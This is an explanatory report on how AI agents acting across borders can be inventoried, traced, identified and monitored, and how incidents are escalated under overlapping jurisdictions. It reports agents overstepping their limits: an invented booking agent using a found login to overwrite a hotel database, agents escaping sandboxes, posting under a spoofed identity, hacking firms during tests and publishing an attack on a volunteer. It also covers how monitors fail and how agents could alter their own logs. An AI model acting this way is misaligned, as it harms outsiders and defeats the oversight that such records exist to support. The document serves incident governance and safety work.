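# Monitoring and Incident Escalation for AI Agents That Operate Across Borders

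## Background: what an agent is and which countries its work touches

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, program code or a payment account. A person asks for a result, such as a hotel room in Rio for under 150 euros, and the agent works out the steps, then searches, compares, fills in forms and pays. Companies now use agents to write software, deal with customers and place orders, and one task can run through computers in several countries within seconds. When an agent does damage, somebody has to notice, stop it, warn whoever it harmed, tell the authorities and settle who is responsible. This is harder across borders because the people who can see the problem and the people who can order the agent to stop may live under different laws.

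### How an agent differs from a chatbot

The term "AI agent" has no fixed legal meaning. The European Commission acknowledges this in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, but holds that the EU's 2024 AI Act still covers agents because its definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to include them. Anthropic (2026), the Californian company behind the Claude models, wrote to the US government in March that the lack of a settled definition is in some ways a healthy sign, since people are still trying very different designs.

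Working definitions depend mainly on whether the system can change things outside itself. NIST, the US standards institute, describes an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. It limited its questions to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves and left out chatbots that nobody has set up to act on their own. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a test they could apply to real products. Among other things, a system had to be able to alter data on a computer, choose its own tools and make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.

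A chatbot usually causes harm through a person who acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can run the code itself. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes two cases from live use. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a production environment, and a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service followed. In February 2026, an agent running on the OpenClaw software wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had turned down its contribution to a software project. Amazon had chosen to run Kiro, but the volunteer had not chosen to use the OpenClaw agent and probably had no contract with anyone behind it.

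An agent that places orders or executes transactions may also take actions that nobody can undo, with no obvious safe state to return to, as Gardhouse and Oueslati point out. Investigators also have a longer event to reconstruct when an agent fails. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts failures that may come down to one input and one output with agent failures, which stretch over many reasoning steps, tool calls and memory reads. Because an agent picks up tools and data sources while it runs, the conditions behind a failure may never have arisen in any test before release.

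### An invented case: the booking agent

A travel firm in the Netherlands offers a booking agent to its customers. The firm built the agent on a model from a Californian developer and runs it on rented servers in Ireland. A customer in Germany asks it to book a room in Brazil. A Brazilian hotel group's reservation system returns an error. Still trying to complete the booking, the agent finds a maintenance login left on a public page. Without being told to, it logs in, overwrites part of the reservations table and leaves a file of guest records open to anyone on the internet.

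That single action has six places attached to it:

| Place | In the example |
| --- | --- |
| Developer's seat | California |
| Deployer's seat | The Netherlands |
| Server that runs the agent | Ireland |
| User | Germany |
| System the agent acted on | Brazil |
| Place of harm | Brazil, plus every country where an exposed guest lives |

The country where the developer is based varies less than one might expect. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, all made by Californian companies. But the server's location can change overnight, because a cloud company can move the work from Dublin to Frankfurt without the travel firm's customers noticing.

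The *developer* is the organisation that builds the underlying model. EU law uses the term "provider" for whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. An agent can therefore have two providers. In the example, the Californian company provides the model and the Dutch firm provides the agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the law treats the model and the agent as separate objects, with different duties for the company behind the model, the company behind the agent, and whoever uses the agent.

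The Dutch travel firm is also the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the agent to work under its own authority. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), authority means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used, not having technical control. The travel firm is therefore still the deployer even though it cannot see inside the Californian model. A firm that commissions work from an agency, and takes no part in deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer.

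The German customer is the *user*. The hotel group and its guests are *affected parties*, meaning people or organisations that the agent harmed. They often have no contract with the agent's developer or deployer, and may not know that an agent was involved. In the same guidelines, the Commission expects an agent that makes bookings to tell the people it deals with that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts, but exempts exchanges between machines that are not meant to reach a person. The booking agent did its damage inside a database, so there was probably no person for it to inform.

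### Why several countries can claim the case

"Jurisdiction" can mean a place with its own laws and authorities (a country, a US state, the EU) or the legal power to act. *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), the American Society of International Law's guide for judges, lists five grounds on which a country may apply its law to conduct. All but two of them, the protection of vital state interests and universal jurisdiction over crimes such as piracy, are relevant to a hotel booking. All five rest on a more general requirement that the state have a "genuine connection" to what it wants to regulate. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, traces this requirement to the Fourth Restatement, the American Law Institute's 2018 summary of US foreign relations law.

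**Territory.** A state may regulate what happens within its borders. Brazil has the clearest claim because the agent altered a system there. The Netherlands can base its claim on the decisions the travel firm made there. Ireland hosted the server, but that may be too weak a connection to support a claim. Ryngaert asks whether clearing a dollar payment through an American bank account gives the United States a genuine territorial connection to the deal, and a rented server that happened to be in Dublin that night raises a similar doubt.

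**Effects.** A state may also regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. This ground would matter more if the hotel group rented its own servers in Virginia, because none of the agent's conduct would then have taken place in Brazil, and Brazil would have to rely on the loss it suffered. The older American cases are hard to apply to agents. In 1911 Justice Holmes wrote of acts "intended to produce and producing" harmful effects, and nobody intended the harm the booking agent caused. Section 409 of the Fourth Restatement, which H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces, requires only that the effect be substantial, so an accidental effect can qualify, though one German customer's lost booking is probably not substantial enough.

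**Establishment.** A state may regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. To decide a company's nationality, the United States sometimes uses its place of incorporation, sometimes its principal place of business and sometimes both. On this ground, the Netherlands may regulate the Dutch firm and the United States may regulate the developer, wherever the harm occurs. But states do not always use this power. Ryngaert notes that American courts read federal statutes as stopping at the US border unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. Some states also claim authority because the victim is their national, which would give Brazil another ground.

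Modern product laws often apply to any company that offers its product in a territory, even if the company has no office there. The EU AI Act works largely this way.

### Article 2 of the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or put systems into service there, wherever they are based. It also covers deployers established or located in the Union, and affected persons located there. Providers and deployers outside the Union are covered where the output of their system "is used in the Union".

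In the booking agent's case, the Dutch firm falls under the Act both as provider of the agent and as a deployer established in the Union. The Californian developer falls under it if it has placed its model on the EU market, which it presumably did by supplying the Dutch firm. The German customer, who was booking a holiday, has no deployer's duties because the Act exempts purely personal use. Hosting alone does not give the company that rents out the Irish servers any of the listed roles. The Act's reference to affected persons leaves out nearly everyone the agent harmed, because the hotel group and most of its guests are outside the Union. The duties of each company within Article 2 depend on the kind of system and on the company's role.

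The reverse case is harder. Suppose a Brazilian firm runs the agent for Brazilian customers, and the agent damages a hotel's system in Lisbon. Only the words "used in the Union" can now bring the firm under the Act. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission reads these words somewhat narrowly. It says that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use downstream should not on its own bind a foreign provider that has put nothing on the EU market, and that a foreign deployer is bound where it foresees use in the Union. The Brazilian firm can hardly call the contact unforeseeable if it sells rooms in Lisbon, but it has a decent argument if its agent reached the Lisbon server by mistake. The guidelines cover only the Act's transparency duties, which they apply to agents as well, and they are not binding (only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning). But if the same reading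 were applied to the Act's other duties, those duties would not cover accidents that no one foresaw.

Tests raise a similar problem. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Pustozerova and colleagues cite incidents from cybersecurity evaluations at Anthropic in which agents went past their intended limits and gained access to outside systems. The wording of Article 2 does not settle whether a test that was supposed to stay in the laboratory becomes a real-world test once the agent gets out.

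### Making rules, hearing cases, enforcing decisions

International law does not clearly rank these overlapping claims. The Third Restatement of 1987 treated it as a rule of international law that a state should not apply its law when doing so would be unreasonable. Ryngaert agrees with the Fourth Restatement that too few states follow such a rule for it to count as custom, but he thinks general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality still restrain states to some extent. The US Supreme Court has called case-by-case balancing too complex to be workable. So Brazil, the Netherlands and the United States may all properly apply their own laws to the same overwritten table.

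What each country can do about an agent's work depends on its jurisdiction, meaning its power to *prescribe*, *adjudicate* and *enforce*. Prescribing is making law that applies to people, property or conduct. Adjudicating is applying that law to someone, mainly through courts. Enforcing is compelling compliance.

Brazil can make rules about damage to computers in Brazil, and its courts may well hear the hotel group's claim against the travel firm. But Brazilian officials cannot seize money from a Dutch bank account. The American Society of International Law describes enforcement as primarily territorial. The United States may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even if its courts had jurisdiction to give it, and police may investigate in another country only if that country consents. Brazilian police therefore need Ireland's consent to collect the logs there.

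Under a 2014 Supreme Court decision, an American court cannot hear claims about wrongs committed entirely overseas against a multinational that is not "essentially at home" where the court sits, unless the court has some specific link to the claim. The hotel group could probably sue the developer in California but would struggle to sue the Dutch firm there. In practice, the company, the money and the evidence may all be outside the country with the strongest reason to act.

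### From record to responsibility

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes or contributes to harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The booking agent would have produced a near miss if the hotel group's system had refused the login. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares official definitions, which differ on whether near misses count. The OECD, the intergovernmental body whose definition many others borrow, requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes near harm. The EU's "serious incident" is a narrower legal category of actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, that must be reported by a deadline. California's "critical safety incident" can include, under certain conditions, a model deceiving its developer to get around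 controls, even before anyone is hurt.

How to count incidents is also unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. If the booking agent does the same thing to forty hotels in twelve countries, the answer determines whether any single authority sees the pattern. NIST's *AI Incident Response* proposes another division, between attacks on an AI system and harm from its misuse or malfunction. An agent that obeys hidden instructions on a hotel's web page and then wrecks the hotel's database seems to fit both categories.

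*Escalation* means passing an incident to people with more authority, inside or outside an organisation. In the example, the travel firm keeps a record of which agents it runs and what they touch. Its monitoring software, or more likely a receptionist in Brazil, notices the missing reservations. An engineer raises the alarm, and an authorised person stops the agent. The firm warns the hotel group, reports to whichever authorities the law requires and preserves its logs, which investigators in Brazil then have to obtain from Ireland. Courts or insurers divide the loss among the firm, the developer and perhaps the hotel group, which left its login exposed. A government that finds a fault likely to recur may alert other governments. A failure at an early step undermines the later ones, since nobody can stop an agent they cannot find. Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single organisation can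 see all the signs of harm, and Pustozerova and colleagues consider it an open question, in both law and engineering, how to handle agents that span several jurisdictions.

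## Recording which agents are running and where they act

When the Brazilian hotel group finds its reservations table overwritten, its staff need a way to trace the damage to the Dutch travel firm. The firm then has to work out which of the thousands of running copies of its agent caused it. Both searches depend on records made before the incident, and on the two companies' records sharing some information.

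### The first proposals for agent IDs

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and several co-authors proposed three kinds of record: identifiers that show which agents are taking part in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and logs of activity. Developers could already watermark generated text and images, but an identifier would also cover what an agent does with its tools, such as making a payment.

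*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what such an identifier would contain. The model is an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. The paper proposes an ID for each *instance* of an AI system, roughly one user's session with its own history, because two copies of the same model can behave differently if they have different instructions or if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID would hold a unique string and attributes such as the deployer's name, past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that this one had created or that had created it.

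Chan and his co-authors give the example of a user whose agent creates sub-agents to make scam phone calls. The telephone company logs each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. They concede that the police might be able to do this without the IDs by tracing internet addresses, but more slowly.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes *identity binding*, which means checking who a person or company is, then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Car licence plates work this way, since anyone can read a plate but needs the register to link it to a name.

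### What the travel firm should write down

An inventory is a list of the agents a company runs, with enough detail to find any one of them again. For the booking agent it would need roughly this:

| What to record | In the example | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and exact version | The Californian developer's model, by release | Other firms on the same release may have the same fault |
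| Agent version | The travel firm's instructions and tool list that day | Shows whether the firm's own change caused the failure |
| Running copy | The instance that started for one customer at 14:02 | Lets an engineer stop one copy and leave the others running |
| Sub-agents | A price checker and a payment agent | They may have acted in their own name |
| Authority | The German customer's request, through the firm's account | Shows who asked for what |
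| Permissions | Search, reserve, pay | Shows which actions went beyond the limits |
| Server region | Dublin at the time | Determines whose police can seize the machine's logs |
| Systems touched | The hotel group's booking interface, then its database | Shows whom to warn |

The permissions row needs two entries because what an agent may do can differ from what it does. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording both the tools available by design and the tools the agent actually used, with the arguments it passed and the responses it got. They make the same distinction for autonomy. They also want the record to show, for every tool call, whether the agent was using the customer's permissions or its own account. The difference between permitted and actual use is central to the example, where the agent used the hotel's maintenance login though nobody had given it that login.

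A list of agents kept by hand goes out of date quickly. *AI Trust OS* (2026) argues for building the list from monitoring data instead. Monitoring software already records each call an agent makes to a model, including which agent made it, and these records produce a fuller and more current list than any kept by hand. I expect this to hold only for agents connected to the monitoring software.

 An agent that an employee runs on a personal laptop would appear in neither list.

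The firm should record the server region for each step of a task rather than once per agent, because the region can change during the task.

### How phone networks and the mobile agents of the 1990s handled movement

Mobile networks solve a similar problem when someone takes a phone abroad. Every subscriber has a permanent entry in one database, called the home location register in older networks, at their home operator. Each network also keeps a visitor location register of the phones currently in its area.

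When a German subscriber switches on a phone in São Paulo, the Brazilian network reads the subscriber number on the SIM card. The first three digits are a country code, so the network asks a German operator whether to accept the phone. The German operator records which Brazilian register now has the phone, sends the subscriber's permissions and tells the previous network to delete its entry. When somebody calls the subscriber, the German operator checks this record, and the Brazilian network supplies a temporary number to route the call. Newer networks use the same arrangement with different names for the databases.

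In the 1990s a "mobile agent" was a program that could stop on one computer, move to another with its data and carry on there. IBM's Aglets and General Magic's Telescript worked this way. Their designers had several ways of finding a program that had moved:

- **Home registry.** The agent reports each move to the machine that created it. One lookup finds the agent, as long as the home machine is working.
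- **Forwarding pointers.** Each machine keeps a note of where the agent went next, and a searcher follows the notes. This needs no central register, but one crashed machine breaks the chain.
- **Directories.** The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, specified a "white pages" service that listed every agent on a platform by its permanent name, and a "yellow pages" service that listed what agents could do.

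Today's agents differ from both because they can run in one country while acting in another. The booking agent's program may stay in Dublin the whole time while its actions take effect in Brazil. A location register would correctly list the program in Dublin but miss the damage in Brazil. The travel firm therefore needs to record where each action takes effect as well as where the program runs.

The home registry still carries over to agents, as a fixed place that always has the current facts about each one. So does the forwarding pointer, which reappears in tracing as a link from each step to the one before it. The visitor register does not carry over. Visitor registers are complete because a phone gets no service until it registers, but an agent can use most websites without registering anywhere.

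### Following one task from Germany to Brazil

A *trace* is a linked record of every step a task took across several computers. Engineers developed distributed tracing for web services in which one click sets off work on many servers. Each timed step is a *span*, and every span carries the same trace number. In the example it would work like this:

1. **Germany to the Netherlands.** The customer presses "book". The travel firm's website generates a random trace number, say one beginning 7c1e, and opens the first span. It stores the customer's account number beside it.
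2. **The Netherlands to Ireland.** The website hands the task to the agent in Dublin. The request includes a short header with the trace number and the number of the span that sent it. The agent's software opens a new span and records the sender's span as its parent.
3. **Ireland to the model.** Each time the agent calls the Californian developer's model, the software opens another span with the model's name, the duration and the amount of text processed.
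4. **Ireland to Brazil.** The agent calls the hotel group's booking interface. The request carries 7c1e, and the hotel's server writes that number into its own log next to the error it returns.
5. **Ireland to Brazil again.** The agent logs in with the maintenance password and overwrites the table. These steps get their own spans, still under 7c1e.

A hotel engineer who finds the identifier 7c1e beside the overwritten rows can send it to the travel firm. The firm can then search for it and retrieve the whole tree, from the Brazilian database back through Dublin to one customer in Germany, without having to tell the hotel the customer's name.

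This works only if the hotel's software records the incoming number. The World Wide Web Consortium has standardised the header that carries it, but a company may ignore the header, or discard outsiders' numbers and start its own trace. A direct database connection may not carry the header. The two companies would then have to match their logs by time and internet address, and Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the difficulties of reconstructing such events. The trace number is also random, so the hotel cannot use it to work out whom to ask.

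### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI

Tracing agents across companies requires common names for the operations being recorded. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many monitoring products build on, supplies these names. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define separate spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool. According to *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a paper on agent cost accounting, the conventions now cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which many agents reach their tools.

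The conventions still have the status "Development", so they can change. OpenTelemetry tells existing tools not to switch to a newer version by default, so two products can both follow the conventions and use different field names. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) surveys the formats of several vendors, including Amazon, OpenAI and LangChain, and finds that each vendor publishes its own specification. Support for the conventions is spreading, though. According to the documentation of Honeycomb, a monitoring company, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can emit OpenTelemetry data and fills in many of the AI fields itself.

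Traces break most easily where one agent hands work to another. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so an engineer following a request has to join the logs of every agent it reached. The paper's solution is to include the trace number in the messages between agents. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can add the trace details to a message when one agent sends it and restore them when the next agent receives it.

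Even a complete trace may not show why an agent failed. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes an agent that reads an outdated memory record at step 3 and fails at step 18. OpenTelemetry's spans do not capture how old a memory was or where a piece of reasoning came from. Ordinary monitoring also treats a server's success code as a sign of health. The booking agent's login and its overwriting of the table would both have returned success codes, so the only error in the trace would be the harmless one at the start.

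### How an agent identifies itself to a website

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their internet address or by a line of text in which the software names itself. But anyone can copy the text, and cloud customers share and swap addresses. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) propose that automated visitors sign their web requests instead. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, took up the draft on 1 September 2026.

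Under the draft, the travel firm would create a pair of cryptographic keys, keep the private key and publish the public one at a web address. The agent's software signs each request with the private key and attaches the web address. The hotel's server fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the hotel can log the address as the agent's identifier and can limit or block the agent. The firm can replace its keys without losing its identity, because the address stays the same.

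A valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The minimum signature covers the name of the destination site but not the page or the content of the request. Anyone who observes a signed request could therefore reuse the signature on the same site until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. A minimum signature in the hotel's log would point to the travel firm but would not prove that its agent overwrote the table. To prove that, the firm would also have to sign the page address and a digest of the content, which the draft allows but does not require.

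Agents that deal with other agents can use an *agent card*, which is part of A2A, a protocol that Google created and the Linux Foundation now oversees. The card is a small public file listing the agent's name, provider, capabilities and connection details. It resembles an entry in FIPA's directories, except that each organisation publishes its own cards.

No central body issues agent identifiers, but a company's own systems can issue them for internal use. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an IETF proposal to give agents the kind of identity documents that companies already issue to their server software. On the web, the travel firm would in effect name itself by choosing an address. Cloudflare decides which bots and agents it recognises through its verified bots and signed agents programmes, which *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a registry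 of agent operators that websites could use to check signatures, much as mail servers check the signatures on email.

In cross-border cases, a phone number shows which country's operator to ask, and none of these schemes has an equivalent. A web address ending in .com does not show where its owner is, and domain registries often withhold the names of private owners.

Adoption was low at the last systematic count, which covers products as of 2025. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published stable identifying text and internet addresses that a website could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Six, all enterprise platforms, supported A2A. BrowserUse advertised that it could browse "like a human". *FP-Agent* (2026) reports that bot-detection companies have since begun to support signed requests,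 but describes voluntary schemes as ineffective against browsing agents that do not identify themselves. A missing signature proves little, because most web requests are unsigned.

### Copied credentials, vanished sub-agents and missing logs

A system identifies users by the credentials they present. The booking agent used the hotel's maintenance login, so the hotel's database log would show the maintenance account, and hotel staff would probably suspect a contractor first.

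Attackers can also steal an agent's stored credentials and take over the agent itself, as MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, warned after investigating OpenClaw, the free software behind the February case. Meunier and Major's draft has no way to revoke a key. If someone copied the travel firm's signing key, the firm could only delete the public key from its website and wait, and each hotel would keep accepting the stolen key until it refreshed its copy of the list. *Proof-of-Agentness* notes that an ordinary script can also use an agent's identity, so a valid signature does not show that an AI model was involved.

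Agents have also used human names. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents that had got out of a software sandbox used an old German-language wiki as a message board. They seem to have been working on OpenAI's own tasks, not for customers. Some of their edits appeared under an administrator's name with one Latin "e" replaced by the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. Chan, Kolt and their co-authors had warned that false identities could lead to accusations against innocent people, and advised investigators never to rely on an ID alone.

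Sub-agents make the chain of delegation longer and easier to break. A user can avoid linking a parent agent to its sub-agents by copying the parent's instructions into a new session, or by running the sub-agents with another provider. *The Two-Ledger Model* mentions an IETF draft under which each agent in a chain would carry a signed token showing the delegation, along with a spending limit for the chain. Such tokens would help only if somebody kept them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical investigation that stalls partly because some of the sub-agents no longer exist.

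The logs will often be incomplete or absent. The EU AI Act requires automatic logging and retention for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it does not specify fields for tool calls, memory or delegation. The requirement applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which almost certainly excludes a hotel-booking agent, and the EU has postponed it until at least December 2027. An agent may also be able to alter its own logs if an attacker has compromised it or somebody programmed it to, so the travel firm should send each record to storage that the agent cannot write to.

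### The OpenClaw case: an agent without a known operator

All the methods so far assume a deployer that wants to keep records. But anyone can download an *open-weight* model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run an agent on a home computer. Chan, Kolt and their co-authors left this problem largely unsolved in 2024. They suggested a free service that would issue IDs automatically, like the one that issues websites' security certificates, and noted that websites could refuse agents without an ID.

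In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting library matplotlib, of prejudice. Shambaugh describes the incident in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). An account named MJ Rathbun had offered a code change, and he closed it because the project requires a human who understands the change. The agent then researched him and published the post. It was in live use rather than a test, and it apparently belonged to a private individual, not a company. Shambaugh pointed out that no central actor could shut such agents down, since they run on free software already installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

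Shambaugh had no access to the agent's own logs, so he used the account's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, which a reader showed him how to extract. In a later Shamblog post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, he reported that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that it was running autonomously. The times of day did not reliably indicate the operator's location, because much of the activity responded to other people and seemed to follow American users' hours.

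He also asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they wished, and to prove ownership by posting a secret key from one of the agent's accounts. Like a signed web request, this would show control of the account without revealing a name.

Someone came forward as the agent's operator six days after the attack but remained anonymous. According to Shambaugh's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the operator called the agent a social experiment, said they had supervised it very little and denied ordering the attack. The agent had run on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator had switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see all of its activity. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them because he did not want a witch hunt. The operator's name does not appear to have been publicly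 confirmed since.

The agent's GitHub account was a durable label, but nothing public linked it to a person. GitHub and the model providers presumably hold sign-up or payment details, which a court might order them to disclose. Without the operator's logs, Shambaugh could only estimate what had happened. He gave a 75% probability that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. He acknowledged that the statement and configuration file the operator shared might be invented.

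### Traceability and privacy

Shambaugh concluded that policy should require agents to be traceable to their owners and require platforms to enforce this. But the records that would have exposed his attacker would also cover everyone who uses an agent to look for a doctor, a lawyer or a new job. Chan, Kolt and their co-authors warn that the times and details of activity can identify a user even when the agent's ID contains no name, that websites could track the ID as they track cookies, and that governments could force deployers to reveal who is behind it. *Visibility into AI Agents* adds that such measures could concentrate power in whoever holds the data.

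Meunier and Major try to limit the exposure in their protocol. They advise against long-lived key identifiers and keys tied to individual people. They also make signing optional and say that an agent meant to stay anonymous should not sign. This protects a private user but does not help someone in Shambaugh's position.

Phone networks use a compromise that may suit agents better. Over the air, a phone normally identifies itself by a temporary number, and the network operator keeps the record of which subscriber it belongs to. Chan, Wei and their co-authors suggest a similar system for agents, in which a trusted intermediary would hold the identity of the agent's operator. A hotel or volunteer dealing with the agent would see only that a verified person or company stands behind it, but authorised parties could obtain the name when they needed it for legal action. The intermediary's database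 could become a target for thieves and governments, and when an agent operates across borders, it is unclear which country's authorities could demand a name.

How burdensome this is depends on when websites ask for an ID. Chan, Kolt and their co-authors would start by asking for IDs for large payments and services for contacting people, and would let agents without IDs use other services. Under that rule, the booking agent would need an ID to pay for an expensive room but not to compare prices. The OpenClaw agent might have needed one to post comments on GitHub, but it could still have published its attack on a website that didn't ask for one.

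## Detecting harmful actions after release

The travel firm's trace contains a full record of the damage in Brazil, but nobody at the firm has a reason to open it, because the agent ran thousands of other sessions that day and the only error in this one looks harmless. The first sign of trouble may appear in the firm's logs in Dublin, in the developer's systems in California or at a hotel reception desk in Brazil.

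### Where the first sign can come from

An *action log* records each tool call an agent makes, and the firm can write rules that check the log. For example, a rule that raises an alert whenever the agent uses a login the firm did not issue would have caught the booking agent at once. Such rules take few resources to run and are easy to explain, but someone has to foresee a failure to write a rule for it.

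*Classifiers* are models that sort text or actions into harmful and harmless, so they can catch variations that nobody wrote a rule for. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI companies layer them. Fast filters screen what goes into and comes out of a model while it runs. Slower classifiers recheck whatever the filters flagged, and other monitors periodically search stored logs for failures that the fast filters cannot detect.

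Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act, and a second model can read it. The booking agent's reasoning might have mentioned the maintenance password a step or two before the login, early enough for someone to intervene. But models do not always write down everything that shapes their actions. Fortune (2026) also reported in September that OpenAI researchers and outside safety experts had warned that the company's new Astra model is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

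Security alerts come from the ordinary tools that companies use to spot intruders by signs such as unusual logins or large downloads. These tools work whether the intruder is a person or an agent, so the victim may learn of a break-in before the agent's developer does. Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own agents under test were responsible for the break-in, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

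The first sign of a harmful action is often a complaint. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, where people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The share could be quite different for agents that harm outsiders, but Sidhu and colleagues expect that some harms, especially those spread thinly over many people, will be discovered only when someone affected reports them.

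Big developers depend on outside reports too. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies by guessing passwords during a test in May 2026, and Google learned of it in late July from Irregular, the Israeli firm running the test. In a September letter, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI how it had failed to notice its agents posting nearly 20,000 messages over several weeks on public websites, where any visitor could have seen them.

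In the booking example, each party would see something different:

| Signal | Developer (California) | Cloud host (Ireland) | Deployer (Netherlands) | Affected party (Brazil) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action log | Requests to its model, if it keeps them | Machine and network activity | The whole trace, if it keeps one | Its own server's log |
| Classifier flags | Yes, across many customers | Only if it also sells access to the model | Its own classifiers, and flags the developer passes on | None |
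| Agent's reasoning | Usually in full | Only if it also sells access to the model | Often a summary | None |
| Security alerts | On its own systems | On the machines it rents out | On its own accounts | On the damaged system |
| Complaints | If somebody forwards them | Abuse reports about an address | From its customers | From guests and staff |

The hotel group can see the harm most clearly but has the least information about its cause. The developer could notice that the same model release is causing problems for twelve travel firms, but it cannot see that a reservations table in Brazil has lost its rows.

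### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a developer's customers run 100 million agent sessions a day, and one in a million, or 100 sessions, does harm. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise 90 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones a day. Only about one alert in 1,100 would be real. At five minutes per alert, reading them all would take more than a thousand people working eight-hour shifts.

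These figures are invented, but they show that the result depends mainly on how rare harm is. If one session in a thousand were harmful, the same classifier would raise 90,000 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, and reviewing them all would be worthwhile. At one harmful session in a million, catching every harmful session would add only ten true alerts, while cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% would remove 90,000 false ones.

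This problem is worse for agents because one session contains many steps. If the classifier scored each tool call separately, with the same 0.1% false-alarm rate and 50 calls per session, it would flag nearly 5% of harmless sessions at least once, or almost five million sessions a day, assuming its errors on different calls were unrelated.

The usual remedy is a second check on whatever the first one flags. If the second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps 81 of the 90 true alerts and about 100 of the 100,000 false ones. Nearly half of the 181 remaining alerts are real, and two people could read them in a day. But the second check also drops nine true alerts, raising the total missed to 19 out of 100 cases.

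This calculation multiplies the two error rates, which works only if the checks do not tend to make the same mistakes. Two classifiers trained on the same examples might both mistake a hotel's own technicians for intruders. If the second check repeated the first one's mistake on one false alarm in ten, about 10,000 false alerts would remain and fewer than 1% of all alerts would be real. Checks are less likely to fail together if they use different evidence. For example, one might read the agent's text while the other compares its network connections with a list of systems it has permission to use.

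Human review adds a second check, but reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff wrongly dismissed some automated flags as false positives, which left faulty training environments in use for too long. Those flags concerned training, not agents working for customers, but a reviewer who has just closed several hundred false alerts is likely to be tempted to dismiss a correct one too.

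### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It searched 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found six, from three incidents, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

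The agents were all being tested without the safeguards in customers' versions. Each had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional target. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, which had built the tests, had left the connection open.

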